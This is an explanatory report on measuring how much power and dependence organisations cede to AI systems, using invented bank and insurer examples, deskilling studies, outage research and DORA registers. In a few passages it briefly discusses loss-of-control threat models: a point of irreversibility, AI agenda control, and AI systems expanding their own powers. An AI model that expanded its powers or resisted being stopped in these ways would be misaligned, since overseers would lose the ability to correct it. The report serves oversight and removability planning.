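Power indices also assume that members vote independently. A committee might have two people and three AI agents that separately assess credit, fraud and compliance. Under majority voting, any three members can win a vote, and nine of the ten possible groups of three include at least one person. But if all three agents run on the same model and always agree, they win every vote, even though their combined power on either index is only 60% (20% each).

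*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises this concern for society as a whole. A few companies and models will probably dominate the early market for agents, so a handful of systems could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Power might then move to a small group of people or away from people altogether. A supplier that updated the shared model could change three of the committee's votes at once, so the bank should record which model each agent runs on, who controls it, and when it changes.

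Agreement alone does not show that the agents share a weakness, because they may all be right. The bank can compare their mistakes on past loans whose outcomes it knows. If each agent misjudges 10% of loans and their mistakes are independent, all three should be wrong together on about 1 loan in 1,000. If they are wrong together on 80 in 1,000, the three agents are much closer to one independent adviser than to three.

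### What the end state implies

A single minimal coalition that is decisive for everything may contain no AI system, as in a company whose founder makes every decision. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, calls the only member of a one-member decisive coalition a dictator. The coalition's size shows how concentrated power is, but finding out whether people hold that power requires looking at its members.

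The same paper distinguishes coalitions that are decisive in general from locally decisive coalitions, which settle a particular comparison. The insurer's AI settles small claims alone but has no say in what the company pays its shareholders. An average across all decisions would hide this difference, so an organisation should report decisive coalitions separately for each type of decision.

Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state as a point of irreversibility, but a coalition count cannot show that a loss of control is irreversible. In April, for example, the insurer's AI became the only minimal coalition for claims of up to £500, yet the head of claims could still stop it. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take control back: AI systems would have to return it, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many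 decision processes would be expensive and complex. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates people's effective influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1. It separately considers the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence. People could have little influence today and still be likely to recover it. The rating is only a conceptual shorthand, so the paper gives no way to calculate it for a particular company.

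### Control over the agenda

A participant without a vote can determine the result by choosing the order in which a group considers its options. Suppose the bank has enough money for one of three loans, X, Y and Z, and the members of the original human committee rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

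A majority of the committee prefers loan X to loan Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The committee votes on two of the loans and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with X and Y, Z wins in the end. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins, and if it starts with X and Z, Y wins. An AI that only drew up the agenda could therefore pick any of the three, even though every member voted honestly.

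Cycles like this one may be rare, but leaving out an option can change the outcome even when there is no cycle. Suppose the AI screens loan applications and the committee sees only those that it passes. Approving a loan then requires the AI and two of the three people, while the AI can refuse any loan alone. An analysis of the committee meeting alone would find that the AI had no power, but including the screening stage raises its power to 40% on the Banzhaf index and 50% on the Shapley-Shubik index.

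Zheng and colleagues make the same argument about research, where an actor can shape decisions without the right to approve them if it controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives others see. They cite the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz, who argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision. Boudreaux calls AI agenda control "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options an AI has excluded.

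Some companies deliberately use AI to construct options. Schrage and Kiron (2025), in *The Great Power Shift*, call such systems "intelligent choice architectures", which create, refine, rank and present options, and learn from the results. Schrage and Kiron argue that power will move from the people who make decisions to the people and machines that design the choices. At the drug company Sanofi, AI helps leaders shift money away from weak research projects that they might otherwise keep funding because of what they have already spent. If this works, the AI changes the leaders' options and helps them get more of what they want.

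Another drug company in the article used an AI agent to generate alternative revenue forecasts. At first, finance managers working with the agent produced the most accurate forecasts. The agent later became more accurate without them, and the company gave it authority to set and adjust revenue projections. The agent thus went from supplying options to making the decision. The finance managers' judgement became more or less marginal in this task, although Schrage and Kiron dismiss the fear that capable AI will have this effect on human judgement. The company may still have been right to make the change, since it can compare forecasts with actual revenue.

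The evidence is limited. Schrage and Kiron interviewed senior leaders but give no accuracy figures for the forecasts. They report that organisations using AI in this way achieve better results, but don't compare them with similar organisations that don't use it this way. They produced the article in collaboration with Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company that benefits when businesses adopt AI, and one of its vice presidents is listed as a contributor. They recommend that companies measure the quality and diversity of choices, but don't define either measure.

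### Tracing, auditing and restoring options

The easiest thing to record first is where each option came from. The bank could label each proposal as coming from a person or an AI when it first appears, then record who revises it. Suppose that over a quarter the committee considers 60 ways of restructuring troubled loans, 45 of them from the AI, and adopts 20, 18 of them from the AI. The AI then supplied 75% of the options considered and 90% of those adopted. The committee adopted 40% of the AI's proposals and only 13% of those from people.

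The AI's proposals may have been better. They may also have appeared at the top of the list or come with more polished explanations. To find out, the bank could hide where the proposals came from, put them in the same format and shuffle their order. If the gap remained, it would probably reflect the proposals' content. Labelling a proposal as the AI's or an employee's will sometimes be arbitrary, because an employee may have given the AI the central idea in a prompt. The bank should keep the prompts so that someone can check a sample.

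The next step is to examine what the AI left out, which requires a log of every option it considered and rejected, with its reasons. Suppose the AI screens 500 loan applications and passes 100 to the committee. Experienced lenders could review a random 100 of the 400 rejected applications, mixed with some accepted ones so that they don't know which are which. If they think six of the rejected applications should have reached the committee, the AI has probably excluded about 24 such applications in total, though a sample of this size is consistent with anything from roughly 10 to 50.

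A log can't show options that the AI never generated. For open-ended problems, the bank could ask a separate group of people to propose solutions before seeing the AI's list, then count the good ideas that appear only on the group's list. AI may narrow the range of options. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual short stories but made them less varied as a group. Hill warns that this does not show that executives' options will converge in the same way.

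An option may have deserved a place on the shortlist and still had no chance of being chosen. To test whether exclusions change decisions, the bank could give 50 past decisions to two comparable panels. One panel would see the AI's original shortlists, and the other would see the same shortlists with two excluded options added to each, unlabelled and in the same format. If the second panel picks an added option in ten cases, the AI's filtering could have decided the outcome in about a fifth of the 50 decisions.

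The first panel is necessary because two groups will sometimes disagree even when they see the same list. Extra options can also change which of the original ones people choose, so the bank should count those switches separately. A low number of changes would not prove the filter harmless, because after years of seeing only the AI's shortlists, the panels may have come to prefer the kinds of options it selects. Including some lenders who have never used the system would help test for this.

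The evidence presented with the options also needs checking. A committee might receive a credit score, an industry forecast, an analyst's memo and a risk report that all favour the same loan. If the last three rely on one AI forecast of the borrower's sales, the committee has two independent sources rather than four. Hill argues that adding contributors does not necessarily add independent evidence, because different systems may reuse the same data or start from the same description of the problem.

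The bank can trace each conclusion to its data and model, then change one input to see which conclusions change. For example, it could lower the sales forecast by 20% and ask for all four documents again. If three recommendations turn negative, the committee should treat them as one piece of evidence. Combining several AI outputs can reduce random error, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. In Doshi and colleagues' studies of business models, which Hill also discusses, individual AI evaluations were sometimes inconsistent or biased, but aggregated evaluations came closer to experts' rankings.

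### Conditions that disappear before approval

A committee that has the right options on its list can still choose badly if it does not know what each one depends on. Suppose an analyst concludes, with only moderate confidence, that a borrower can repay if its largest customer renews a contract in March. An AI summarises her analysis as "likely to repay, subject to customer renewal". A manager then shortens this to "able to repay" in the committee's paper. Each step looks like reasonable editing, but the committee never learns about the contract.

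Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for this loss of important conditions, which include assumptions, uncertainty, the origin of the evidence and any dissent. It can produce what Hill calls a "formation-authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that a sound decision needs and those that the approver can find, understand and challenge. Length is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because a long report may hide important conditions that a one-page summary could keep.

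To measure attrition, the bank would collect each version of a recommendation, from the first analysis to the final paper, and mark whether each important condition was kept, weakened or removed. It would then ask the committee members to state the main grounds for their decision and what could undermine it. Suppose the first analysis contained ten important conditions, the final paper kept six, and the members could name four of those. Better summaries would help with the four conditions lost during drafting, but not with the two that were in the final paper and that the members overlooked or forgot.

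People also drop caveats when they summarise, and did so long before generative AI. Hill therefore recommends comparing AI-assisted papers with ordinary human ones before blaming the AI. No one has yet tested the theory, and Hill accepts that it would add little if existing measures of decision quality explained bad decisions equally well.

To test whether the missing conditions matter, the bank could give two comparable panels the same past applications and analysis, but remove the conditions from one panel's papers. If that panel approved loans that the other refused, whoever wrote the summary could change the outcome without voting or choosing the shortlist.

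## Measuring how far an organisation depends on the system

An AI system that writes a committee's papers or chooses its shortlist has influence while it is running. Dependence is about what happens without the system, so usage figures are a poor guide to it. A claims handler might consult the AI on every claim but lose only a few minutes a day without it, while a finance team that runs an AI forecast once a year might have nobody left who can produce one by hand.

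Even people's own sense of dependence doesn't closely follow how often they use AI. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to go without them for four working days. A questionnaire scored each participant's practical reliance on LLMs from 6 to 36. A content creator who used them at least 21 times a day scored 16, the lowest in the group, while an English teacher who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, and the questionnaire measures only how dependent people feel.

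### Output, skill, knowledge and workflow

An organisation can depend on an AI system in several ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Dependence of | What happens without the system | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Staff finish less work, or do it less well, than they do with the system | Quality, time and backlog with and without the system |
| Skill | Staff do the work less well unaided than they used to | Unaided performance now and before adoption |
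| Knowledge | Nobody knows the rules or facts that the system applies | Share of decision types that at least two employees can explain and carry out without the system |
| Workflow | Other software, forms and staffing plans need the system's output | Share of steps that still work with the system off, and the time until the first case gets through |

An organisation can depend on an AI system in one way but not in another. An experienced claims handler who decides 12 claims a day alone and 50 with the AI depends on it for output, but her skill may be intact. Her skill doesn't help if the payment software rejects any claim without a risk score from the AI. Fixing that would take a change to the software, such as a box for entering a score by hand, rather than training. Knowledge can also disappear while skill remains. The AI may have learned from old claims that a certain garage inflates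 its bills, and a capable handler who has never heard of the garage will pay the inflated bills.

Workflow dependence tends to build gradually. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how organisations redesign dashboards around a model's output, cut staff, let their procedures for exceptional cases decay, and adopt other tools that expect machine-generated input. The original decision then becomes harder to reverse, even if everyone regarded it as provisional.

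### How to run a withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, an organisation takes the AI away for a set period and measures how the work changes. The insurer could do it as follows:

1. Before adopting the AI, record how many claims handlers decide per day, how many of a checked sample they get right, and how many claims are waiting.
2. Choose the tasks. They should include the small claims that the AI now settles alone, because handlers get the least practice with those.
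3. Remove the AI from one team for two weeks while the other teams keep it. The AI can go on working in the background with its answers hidden from the team, so that a supervisor can stop a seriously wrong payment.
4. Compare the team's quality, speed and backlog with the baseline and with the teams that still have the AI.
5. Repeat the test every six months with a similar mix of claims.

Comparing the team with other teams measures how much its output depends on the system, and comparing it with the baseline measures how much skill it has lost. The other teams' results also help to identify unusual conditions, such as a storm that brings in hundreds of difficult claims during the test.

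The insurer needs all three measures because people can keep one steady by letting another get worse. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study accepted lower standards for their reading and writing, and some put tasks off until the four days were over. A count of finished tasks would miss the lower standards, and a count of errors would miss the postponed work. One student said they would not have taken part if they had had a coding assignment. A test that relies on volunteers, or lets people choose their dates, can therefore leave out the work they cannot do without the system.

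Daily results are more informative than an average. If handlers decide eight claims a day at the start of the test and 12 by the end, they were probably out of practice and recovered quickly. If they stay at eight, the loss is more serious.

Without a baseline from before adoption, the insurer cannot tell whether its staff have got worse. Suppose each handler now decides ten claims a day without the AI. They have lost a fifth of their speed if they decided 12.5 before adoption, but nothing if they always decided ten. The test would still show how much faster they work with the AI, but the insurer presumably bought it for that speed.

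The invented insurer partly has this problem. The AI was already making recommendations on 6,000 claims in January, so comparing December with January measures only the loss during that year. Old claim files could help if they record who decided each claim and how long it took, though the claims may have been simpler then. An office that has not adopted the AI would be another imperfect comparison.

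### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from roughly the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at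 each centre after it arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Without AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Detection fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

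However, other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group, and that adjustment probably did not remove every difference between the patients.

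Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance had declined. If so, comparing examinations with and without AI would make the AI look more useful than it was. Another possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

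*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Other colonoscopy research has been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a study in Norway that was much closer to a full withdrawal test. They followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more across 5,013 colonoscopies.

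| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those before it was introduced. However, the experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

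The Norwegian figures do not rule out a modest decline in detection. After the AI system was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, although one is for polyps and the other for adenomas.

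The timing also differed. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. That would help an organisation that permanently stops using its system, but not one whose system fails unexpectedly, because its staff would still have the habits they formed while using it.

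Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the study cannot rule out that they would have improved more without AI.

In reply to several letters, Budzyń and colleagues accept that their study generates a hypothesis and does not settle it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Because these periods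 would also give the tested team practice, an organisation that tests only one team may overestimate how well the others would cope.

### Programmers and office workers

Most experiments outside medicine have tested whether people learn less with AI, rather than whether they lose skills they already had. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who used AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not.

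An organisation can become more dependent on AI even if nobody forgets a skill. If a company gives all its new staff AI from their first day, they may never learn to work without it, and the company's ability to do so may decline as older employees retire.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for immediate effects in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and one group had an AI assistant with access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

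Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. They excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, though it remained statistically significant. The insurer could make the same mistake in a withdrawal test by selecting handlers based on their performance with the AI.

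How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that asking for hints is safer.

A school experiment with nearly 1,000 students provides stronger evidence. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam performance by 17% after students lost access to it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

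By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for a task harmed people's performance on follow-up questions without it, and participants with less education did slightly better. But those questions were about the task participants had just completed, and someone might remember an analysis that AI helped to produce and still be unable to do the next one alone.

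People's results with AI are a poor estimate of what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people systematically performed better while using AI than they did later on their own. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker initial skills could explain some of this difference.

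None of these experiments followed experienced employees through months of ordinary work, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that the recent results do not establish lasting skill loss. All ten of Oh and colleagues' participants believed that LLMs had impeded their skills, and one, a junior developer, felt unable to "even catch a bug". But six were students, and the study had no baseline and did not measure participants' output. An employer that wants to know whether its programmers or analysts are losing skills will have to test them.

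### Outages and bans

Service failures and government bans create natural experiments by removing AI. Staff cannot prepare for an outage or schedule it for a quiet day, so outages avoid some of the problems with voluntary tests.

In an early case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the effect on Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been hindering their work.

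*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the ban was short, that some of the developers may not have used ChatGPT before it, and that others may have used virtual private networks to get around it. These problems can hide a real effect. If one developer in five had used ChatGPT and losing it reduced those developers' output by 10%, average output across all developers would fall by only 2%.

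Other researchers used share prices and reached a different conclusion. Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study of how the relative stock market value of Italian firms changed during the ban, and reports that the ban harmed firms' productivity. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have overestimated how much firms were using ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only a few months old at the time, so the ban provides little evidence about organisations that have since built AI into their daily work.

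More recent interruptions have affected far more users. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. Oh and colleagues cite news reports that workers struggled without ChatGPT, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how much office work was lost in this or later outages.

Financial markets are easier to study because they record every trade. SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research on eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. SMU, the Singapore university where the researchers work, reports that trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages. Some investors had evidently come to rely on ChatGPT, but the fall in trading does not show that they had lost the ability to analyse companies themselves,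 because they may have just waited for ChatGPT to return.

Newer studies cover more outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on how shares react to news with and without outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Including several services is useful because people may switch between them, so an outage of one service may understate dependence on AI in general. One of Oh and colleagues' participants, for example, normally moved from ChatGPT to Grok, another chatbot, when they wanted a different view.

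The insurer could apply He's method to its own outages. If the AI fails from 10am to noon on a Tuesday, the insurer can compare the number of claims decided in those two hours with the number decided in the same hours on previous Tuesdays. It should also compare the whole week's total with previous weeks. If handlers decide 50 fewer claims than usual during the outage but make up those 50 by Friday, the outage delayed work without reducing it. Reviewing a sample of the decisions made during the outage would show whether quality fell.

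A short outage can also show which software stops working and whether anyone can find the manual procedure. It cannot show whether staff have lost skill unless the insurer knows how well they worked before it adopted the system. It also cannot show what would happen in a long absence, because staff can postpone difficult claims for two hours but not for two months. Over two months, they might also regain their speed, and the insurer could hire more people.

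### Fallback capacity at the insurer

Fallback capacity is the share of the normal workload that people could handle to standard without the AI system:

fallback capacity = (number of staff × cases each can handle unaided) ÷ normal number of cases

In January the insurer has 40 handlers who could each decide 250 claims a month unaided. By December it has 16, and they are out of practice with the claims the AI now settles.

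| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 40 | 16 |
| Claims each could decide unaided, per month | 250 | 200 |
| Total they could decide unaided, per month | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Fallback capacity | 100% | 32% |

Most of the fall comes from having fewer staff. If the insurer retrained the 16 handlers until they could again decide 250 claims each, fallback capacity would rise only to 40%. If it had kept all 40 at the slower speed, capacity would be 80%. A test of individual skill would show the 20% decline but not the larger effect of losing staff.

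Assuming 20 working days in a month, 500 claims arrive each day, and without the AI the handlers could decide 160 of them. The backlog would grow by 340 claims a day and reach 1,700 after five days. If the AI stayed off, a claim at the back of that queue would wait more than ten working days for a decision.

The insurer could reduce the harm by deciding the most valuable claims first. Using the earlier averages, 3,200 claims could include all 1,000 of the £20,000 claims and 2,200 of the £3,000 claims, which together account for 78% of the money. This optimistically assumes that large claims take no longer than small ones. Deciding claims in this order would also leave 6,800 customers waiting, including everyone with a small claim, and some of them may need the money urgently.

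The insurer should get the figure of 200 claims per handler from a withdrawal test. Managers' estimates may be too high, since participants in Oh and colleagues' study often underestimated how long their tasks would take without an LLM. The insurer should also count only decisions that meet its standard. If checks found that 10% of the handlers' unaided decisions didn't meet it, the December figure would drop from 32% to 29%.

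A fallback capacity below 100% can be sensible. Keeping 24 extra handlers in case the AI fails would be expensive, and the insurer might be able to bring in another system quickly. It could instead set a minimum, such as enough staff to decide every urgent claim for a month, and check twice a year that it still has enough. Letting capacity fall to 32% without anyone having calculated it would be hard to defend.

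### Predictions about growing reliance

Shu and Wei predict how dependence will develop across organisations. They argue that AI safety should focus on who can make decisions that are very hard to reverse. They measure a participant's decision power by multiplying the number of decisions it makes, how much each matters, how widely they take effect, and the share that take effect without substantive review or reversal by anyone else.

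Shu and Wei predict what will happen in organisations that make it easier to carry out AI decisions without strengthening the limits on what AI may do. Those limits cover irreversible decisions, control over critical resources, and an AI system's ability to expand its own powers. Where they are weak, Shu and Wei expect AI to start a growing share of actions, people to intervene less, and exception handling to become concentrated in a few AI systems.

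Exceptions matter for dependence because they are often the last part of a job that people still practise. Suppose the insurer has 500 unusual claims a month that its ordinary rules do not cover. In January people resolve 450 of them, and in December a single AI system resolves 400. Handlers would have little recent experience with either routine or unusual claims. The insurer could track the share of exceptions that its busiest AI system resolves and the share of actions that AI starts, such as requesting documents or opening a fraud investigation.

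The paper represents growing lock-in with the equation

m(t + 1) = m(t) + δs(t)

Here m is how closely the rest of the organisation has adapted to the AI system, s is the system's share of the tasks, and δ is how quickly the organisation adapts. If δ is positive, m can never fall, so lock-in is built into the equation and the equation cannot be evidence for it. A real insurer might prevent some lock-in by regularly testing withdrawal of the system and keeping its manual procedures up to date.

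Shu and Wei acknowledge that their work is theoretical and its predictions still need testing. They suggest studying software operations, where researchers could count how many deployments and repairs AI tools start and how often people override them. A rise in AI-started deployments and repairs would alone be weak support for the predictions, since any successful automation would produce one. A better test would compare organisations that use AI to a similar extent but place different limits on it, to see whether exceptions become more concentrated and people intervene less where the limits are weak.

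## Measuring whether the system can be removed

If the AI were removed without warning, the insurer's 16 remaining handlers could decide only 32% of its claims. With a year's warning, the insurer could hire and train more people or install a different system. Measuring removability therefore requires figures for the time and money needed to replace the AI, as well as for fallback capacity.

### Switching off, replacing and returning the work to people

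"Removing the AI" can mean three different things. If the insurer switches the system off, claims pile up until someone else decides them. If it replaces the supplier, a different AI takes over settling claims. AI's share of decisions falls only if the insurer returns the work to people.

An insurer that can change AI supplier over a weekend depends very little on that supplier, but it may still be unable to work without AI. The point of irreversibility in Moon and Boudreaux's model concerns people's ability to take decisions back, so a quick change of supplier is no evidence that an organisation is far from that point. The insurer should record a separate time for each kind of removal, such as three hours to switch the system off, two months to replace it and seven months to return the work to people.

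### Four questions about removal

| Question | Measure | Invented result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the insurer stop the system technically? | Time from the order to the AI's last action | 3 hours |
| Is anyone authorised to stop it? | Share of the system's running time when an authorised person is on duty | 24% |
| Can the work continue? | Time until the insurer can handle its normal workload to standard | About 7 months, using people |
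| Can the insurer undo past effects? | Share of wrong decisions it can find and correct, and the cost of doing so | Unknown, with 35,000 claims to check |

The insurer should report the four results separately. A good average would be no comfort if nobody had the authority to stop the system.

To measure the stopping time, the insurer can give the order to stop in a drill and then search its logs for the last thing the AI did. If it timed only how long the recommendations took to vanish from handlers' screens, it might record two minutes while the payment system was still releasing a batch that the AI had approved earlier, or while a second copy of the model was still running in the fraud team's software.

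According to the insurer's decision register, only the head of claims may stop the system. She works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24%, while the AI settles claims around the clock. Naming two deputies would be an easy way to raise that percentage. Even when she is on duty, she may not act, especially if stopping the system would create a backlog for which she would be blamed. The insurer can get some evidence of this from past incidents by measuring the time between the first warning and the order to stop.

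The last question is about decisions that have already taken effect. Suppose the insurer discovers at the end of December that the AI has been misreading one policy term since April. The AI settled 3,000 claims a month alone from April to August and 5,000 a month from September, a total of 35,000. The 16 handlers, each checking 200 claims a month, would need about 11 months to check them all if they did nothing else. The insurer could shorten the work by searching for claims that involve the term, provided it had kept the claim files and a record of which model version decided each one.

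The insurer may be unable to undo some errors even after it finds them. It can pay a customer whose claim it wrongly refused, but it may not be able to recover an overpayment that another customer has spent. A late payment won't undo the damage if rain came through someone's roof for six months. The insurer could draw a random sample of past decisions and estimate what share it could still correct fully, partly or not at all.

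The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that organisations have working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that the people responsible understand their role. These recommendations correspond to the first two questions. NIST treats decommissioning, which is permanent, separately, and recommends procedures for phasing systems out safely and without creating new risks. For example, an insurer that deleted its claims model along with all its logs could no longer explain a past decision to a customer who complained about it.

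NIST sets no numerical thresholds, so two organisations could both report that they follow the framework even if one needs ten minutes to stop its system and the other needs a week.

### Time to restore at the insurer

If the supplier withdraws and no replacement is available, the time the insurer needs to return its normal workload to people is

T = (W ÷ c − n) ÷ h

Here W is the number of claims a month, c is the number each handler can decide unaided in a month, n is the number of handlers, and h is the number of new handlers the insurer can train a month. If each handler can decide 200 claims a month, the insurer needs 50 handlers to cover 10,000. It has 16, so it needs 34 more. Training them at five a month would take 6.8 months, but the supplier has to give only three months' notice.

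The table below assumes that training begins on the day of the notice, five people finish at the end of each month, and the AI is removed after three months.

| Month after notice | Handlers | Claims they can decide | Backlog at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 6,200 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 36 | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 41 | 8,200 | 8,400 |
| 7 | 46 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| 8 | 51 | 10,200 | 9,000 |

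In month 8 the insurer can handle its normal workload again, but it still has a backlog of almost a month's claims. With 51 handlers it would reduce that backlog by only 200 claims a month, so clearing it would take nearly four more years. The insurer should therefore report both the time to restore normal capacity and the longer time until customers get normal service.

The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that new handlers immediately work as fast as the old ones and that nobody resigns. If one handler left each month, the insurer would gain only four a month and T would rise to 8.5 months.

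The insurer could close the gap by negotiating seven months' notice, keeping 35 handlers on its staff, or finding a way to train 12 people a month. It could also prepare a second supplier whose system takes two months to install. That would probably cost the least, but the insurer would be no more able to work without AI.

### The register that EU financial firms keep

The most developed instrument for recording removability comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the templates. If the invented insurer were in the EU and bought its claims AI as a cloud service, part of its entry might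 look like this:

| Field | Permitted answers | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | One of 19 types | Software as a service |
| Notice period, for each side | Number of calendar days | 90 and 90 |
| Reliance on the service | Not significant, low, material or full | Full |
| Recovery time objective for claims handling | Number of hours | 48 |
| Substitutability of the supplier | Not substitutable, highly complex, medium complexity or easy | Medium complexity |
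| Last audit of the service | Date | None |
| Exit plan | Yes or no | Yes |
| Reintegration of the service | Easy, difficult or highly complex | Highly complex |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low, medium, high or not assessed | High |
| Alternative suppliers identified | Yes, no or not assessed | Yes |

A firm that calls a supplier "not substitutable" or "highly complex" to substitute must also give the reason, which can be a lack of real alternatives, difficulty in moving data and work elsewhere, or both. Recording the reason is useful because the remedies differ. For example, keeping data in a standard format makes migration easier but does not create a rival supplier.

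The definitions of reliance are fairly specific. "Full" reliance means that a disruption would interrupt or damage the firm's work immediately, severely and for a long period. "Material" reliance means that a disruption lasting more than a few minutes or hours would have significant but manageable effects. Other answers are harder to compare because each firm writes its own definitions of low, medium and high impact. For example, one insurer might call a week's delay "medium" while another calls it "high".

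The insurer's recovery time objective is 48 hours, but its staffing figures imply that people would need about seven months to take over the claims. Both entries can be accurate, since an objective is a target and the insurer may be counting on a replacement system. The template has no field for how long recovery took when the firm last tried it.

The exit-plan field has a similar weakness. DORA requires firms to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically, but the register records only a yes or no, so a firm that rehearsed its plan last month gives the same answer as one whose plan is four years old.

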